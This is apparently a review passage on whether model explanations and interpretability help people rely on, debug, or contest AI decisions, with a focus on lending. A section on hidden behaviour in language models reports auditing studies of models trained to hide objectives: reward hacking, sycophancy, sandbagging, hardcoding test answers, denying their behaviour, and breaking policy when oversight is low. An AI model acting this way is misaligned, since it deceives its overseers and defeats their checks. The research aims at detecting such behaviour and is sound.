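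In lending, the answer is less clear than it was when Rudin wrote. Boosted trees were the strongest conventional method on the recent credit data, and TabPFN-3 usually beat them. A lender can measure the gap by testing its best readable model and TabPFN-3 on the same recent loans, using the metric that matters to its business. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes the trade-off as arising only when no accurate model is readable, so that choosing a readable one means losing accuracy. Whether interpretability is worth that loss depends on what the lender wants it for.

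Complex models are more accurate at recognising images and producing text or code. Babic and Cohen think that people who need a readable model should openly accept the loss of accuracy instead of relying on explanations of a black box. A less accurate model could still lead to better decisions if people who read it catch enough of its mistakes. Suppose a readable model makes 12 more mistakes per 1,000 patients than a black box. If doctors catch 20 more mistakes because they can see how the model works, and don't overrule it when it is right, patients are better off with the readable model. If doctors catch only five more, the hospital should prefer the black box.

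## Whether explanations serve the purposes they are asked to serve

Researchers can test whether doctors and other users catch more of a model's mistakes when they can understand how it works, and whether explanations help engineers find faults in a model or rejected loan applicants challenge the decision. If interpretability is a means to such goals, as Krishnan argues, the results of these tests matter more than any definition of the word.

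### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

People rely on a model appropriately if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether readable models help people do this. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

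The researchers varied only how they presented the models, which all gave the same predictions. Some participants had a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used eight. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only the predicted price. In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of 12 more apartments, those with a model guessed its prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves.

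People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature model, whose weights were hidden, although on average people would have done better by accepting the model's price. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Seeing the weights made people correct this price less.

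The second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had the same result. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harm disappeared. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, by warning some of them about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse when they were not warned, but there was no significant difference when they were.

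A lender could use both remedies by having loan officers form a view before they see the score and by flagging unusual applications. The experiments also give some evidence for readable models. The researchers designed the odd apartments by looking at the weights and noticing how much the model added for a bathroom, so someone with time to study a readable model can predict where it will fail, even if people making one estimate after another don't notice. The participants were lay people, and trained staff might do better.

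Later studies have mixed results too. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, which reviews 20 papers on explainability, reports that explanations sometimes increased trust and reliance, particularly when heatmaps accompanied complex visual tasks. More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. In other studies, explanations slowed people down or, especially when people got several kinds at once, took more mental effort.

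*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment that measured appropriate reliance directly. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it gave the advice in separate parts. However, the experiment found no evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

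Appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at spotting a model's mistakes, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model is right in 80 cases out of 100, and people follow it 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong. They correctly follow it in 64 cases and correctly overrule it in 4, so they rely on it appropriately in 68. If an explanation makes them follow it 85% of the time, the figures become 68 and 3, for a total of 71. Appropriate reliance has risen by three points, but people now miss one more mistake. In the actual experiment, people didn't overrule bad advice measurably less often, so the gain may not have come with more missed mistakes.

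In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system also used its explanations more often, while people who used the underlying evidence said they relied on the system less. The correlations were small, and people who already trusted the system may have been more willing to accept its explanations. Some participants did use explanations as intended, treating faulty logic as a sign that the decision was unreliable.

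### What many experiments show together

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had an AI's advice with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, but only 0.09 better than people who had the advice alone, so most of the benefit came from the advice. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.09 is less than one point.

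Even 0.09 may be too high an estimate of the gain from explanations. The gain was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the studies with the lowest risk of bias and 0.28 in those with the highest. Results also varied between studies, so a small average doesn't rule out larger benefits for particular tasks.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) considers an ideal reasoner who has a model's inputs and prediction and knows how these relate to the outcome. It proves that an explanation calculated from the inputs and prediction can't improve this reasoner's decisions, because the reasoner could already work out everything the explanation contains. Real people can't work all of this out, so an explanation may help them use the information they have, but it gives them no new facts about the case.

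Guo and colleagues recommend checking how much decisions could improve before testing an explanation. In their example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy, which is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0.5. If 40% of patients have the disease, a doctor who treats them all alike does best by never doing a biopsy, and averages 0.5. If the records show that half the patients have a 70% risk and the other half a 10% risk, the doctor can do biopsies only on the first half and average (0.7 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.6. No explanation based on these records could add more than 0.1. Using real hospital data, Guo and colleagues estimated the possible gain at about 0.12, so explanations could have helped. If the possible gain had been close to zero, a disappointing experiment would have revealed little about the explanations.

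People may also need practice with feedback before explanations help them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same 74 studies and found that only ten had told participants the right answers during the task. When people got explanations without this feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty interval for this estimate includes zero.

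None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them could account for the difference. Still, people may plausibly have to see a model fail before they can learn which explanations to distrust. The feedback may also have to cover the right cases. Participants in the apartment experiments learned the real prices of the apartments they practised on, but this evidently didn't prepare them for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Loan officers are in a harder position, because they may wait a year to find out whether a borrower defaults and never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

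### Data scientists and planted faults

Developers also use explanations to check a model before anyone relies on it. Researchers can test how well this works by planting faults and counting how many people notice them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) took American census records from 1994, added problems that data scientists often face, and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company examined the results. Six had an additive model that they could view as graphs, like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia patients, and five had SHAP values for a boosted-tree model.

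| Problem | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The average age replaced some high earners' real ages | 4 |
| The data were too old for current use | 10 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |
| Two features recorded the same education | 3 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Twenty mistakes were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The average age was 38, so the charts showed a spike in predicted income at that age. One participant noticed the spike, couldn't explain it, and decided that it "makes sense". Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

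Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and, for about half of them, rearranged the feature labels so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but about as willing as the others to deploy it. Few people in either group mentioned any suspicions.

People with the additive model read the charts more accurately than people with SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the labels were wrong. This supports Rudin's preference for models that people can read directly, although the two groups also had different underlying models. The study shows that even specialists may use an explanation to reassure themselves instead of checking the model. Neither part of the study included people without a tool, so the results can't show whether the tools helped or hindered.

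One data scientist told Krishna and colleagues that they would trust a model's prediction to refuse a loan if the explanation showed a past bankruptcy counting towards refusal, but not if it showed the bankruptcy counting towards approval. This is a sensible way to catch an absurd model, though a model with a serious fault could pass this test if its explanation was plausible but false.

### Hidden behaviour in language models

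In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the designers wanted. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. This shows that people can find a planted objective, but the number of successful teams doesn't show how much any one tool helped. The same people also can't repeat the search once they know the answer.

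Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent because it can start afresh with each tool. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent could always chat with a model, and in most tests it had one other tool. After each search for the hidden behaviour, it made ten guesses, and the search succeeded if any was right.

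With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI to write many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. On the models easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

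One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of this model, 1 of 16 searches found it using chat alone. Adding a tool that splits internal activity into recognisable features raised this to 8, and adding one that describes the activity in words raised it to 14. But two tools that only used prompts found it in 15. Access to the internals would have helped a developer, but prompts could have revealed at least as much.

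The agent also overlooked good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The model's internal features pointed to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of testing for cheating. The data scientists who accepted the spike at 38 made a similar mistake. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may make better use of such evidence.

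These results fit the view in *EIS II* that an engineer should use whichever method works, but they don't show that prompting is enough. On the models that were hardest to investigate, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a separate 2025 exercise in which access to outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Many outsiders still have to rely on prompting. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need a model's weights, which the makers of many leading models keep secret.

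Tools that inspect a model's internals may be more useful when the model's own explanations are false. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, a model might break a safety policy if oversight was low, logging was off and the risk was high. A third of the models were also trained to explain their real rule, a third to give a false explanation based on unrelated facts, and a third were not trained to explain their decisions. An AI investigator saw ten of each model's decisions and had to predict 90 more.

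When the explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based feature attributions improved the predictions by three to five percentage points, while most of the other internal tools didn't reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradients reflected which facts drove the decision, while the other tools mostly picked up which facts were in the input, whether or not the model used them.

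This modestly supports post-hoc explanation where people most need a check on a model's output. But the investigator couldn't choose which ten decisions to see, and an auditor who can run the model freely might learn as much by changing one fact at a time.

### Contesting a decision

The participants in these experiments priced apartments, judged other people's cases or looked for faults. They were in the position of a loan officer or developer, not an applicant with a refusal to appeal, so the results provide little evidence about whether an explanation helps someone contest a decision.

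In Haag's analysis, counterfactual explanations had no detectable effect on how accurately people classified cases, with an estimate of −0.02 standard deviations and a range from −0.26 to 0.21. This is a weak argument against the CJEU's suggestion that companies give people such explanations after a refusal, because an applicant wants to know what would have changed the result.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* is closer to the applicant's situation, because it studied people without medical training who read radiology reports with an AI's help. Their decisions were more accurate when the AI gave explanations. People need to understand a document to contest it, but they also have to spot an error, show that it mattered and get someone to correct it. Glenn Rodríguez spotted an error in his COMPAS form but did not manage the other two steps.

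An experiment could test these steps by planting errors in simulated loan applications and giving refused participants different notices. Suppose 1,000 people receive refusals, 50 of them because of an error:

| Notice | Appeals by the 50 with an error | Appeals by the other 950 |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not meet our standards" | 10 | 190 |
| The recorded facts that counted against them | 35 | 95 |
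| "Most people who appeal succeed" | 35 | 665 |

These invented numbers show why the experimenter has to count both groups. The second and third notices lead to the same number of justified appeals, but only the second helps people tell whether they have grounds to appeal. The total number of appeals would be misleading, because it falls from 200 to 130 with the second notice even though more people with an error appeal. It would also fall if a lender's explanations were so persuasive that nobody appealed, which is the danger Wasserman Rozen and colleagues describe.

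### What the tests mean for the dispute

Krishnan's advice to start from the goal is sound. Seeing the weights of a two-feature model helped people predict its output but not correct its mistakes, so a lender couldn't know from the word "interpretable" which benefit to expect. But replacing the word with a goal isn't enough either. Even for a goal that sounds concrete, such as "appropriate reliance", a single score can rise without people getting any better at recognising bad advice.

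Explanations improve decisions too little on average for their benefit to be assumed, so people who defend them as a decision aid now have to show that a particular explanation helps particular users. The case is stronger where users regularly find out whether the model was right, or where developers have time to study a readable model before anyone uses it.

These results count less against Vredenburgh's defence of a right to explanation. A notice that lets an applicant find an error in their file serves its purpose even if it would not improve the loan officer's decisions.
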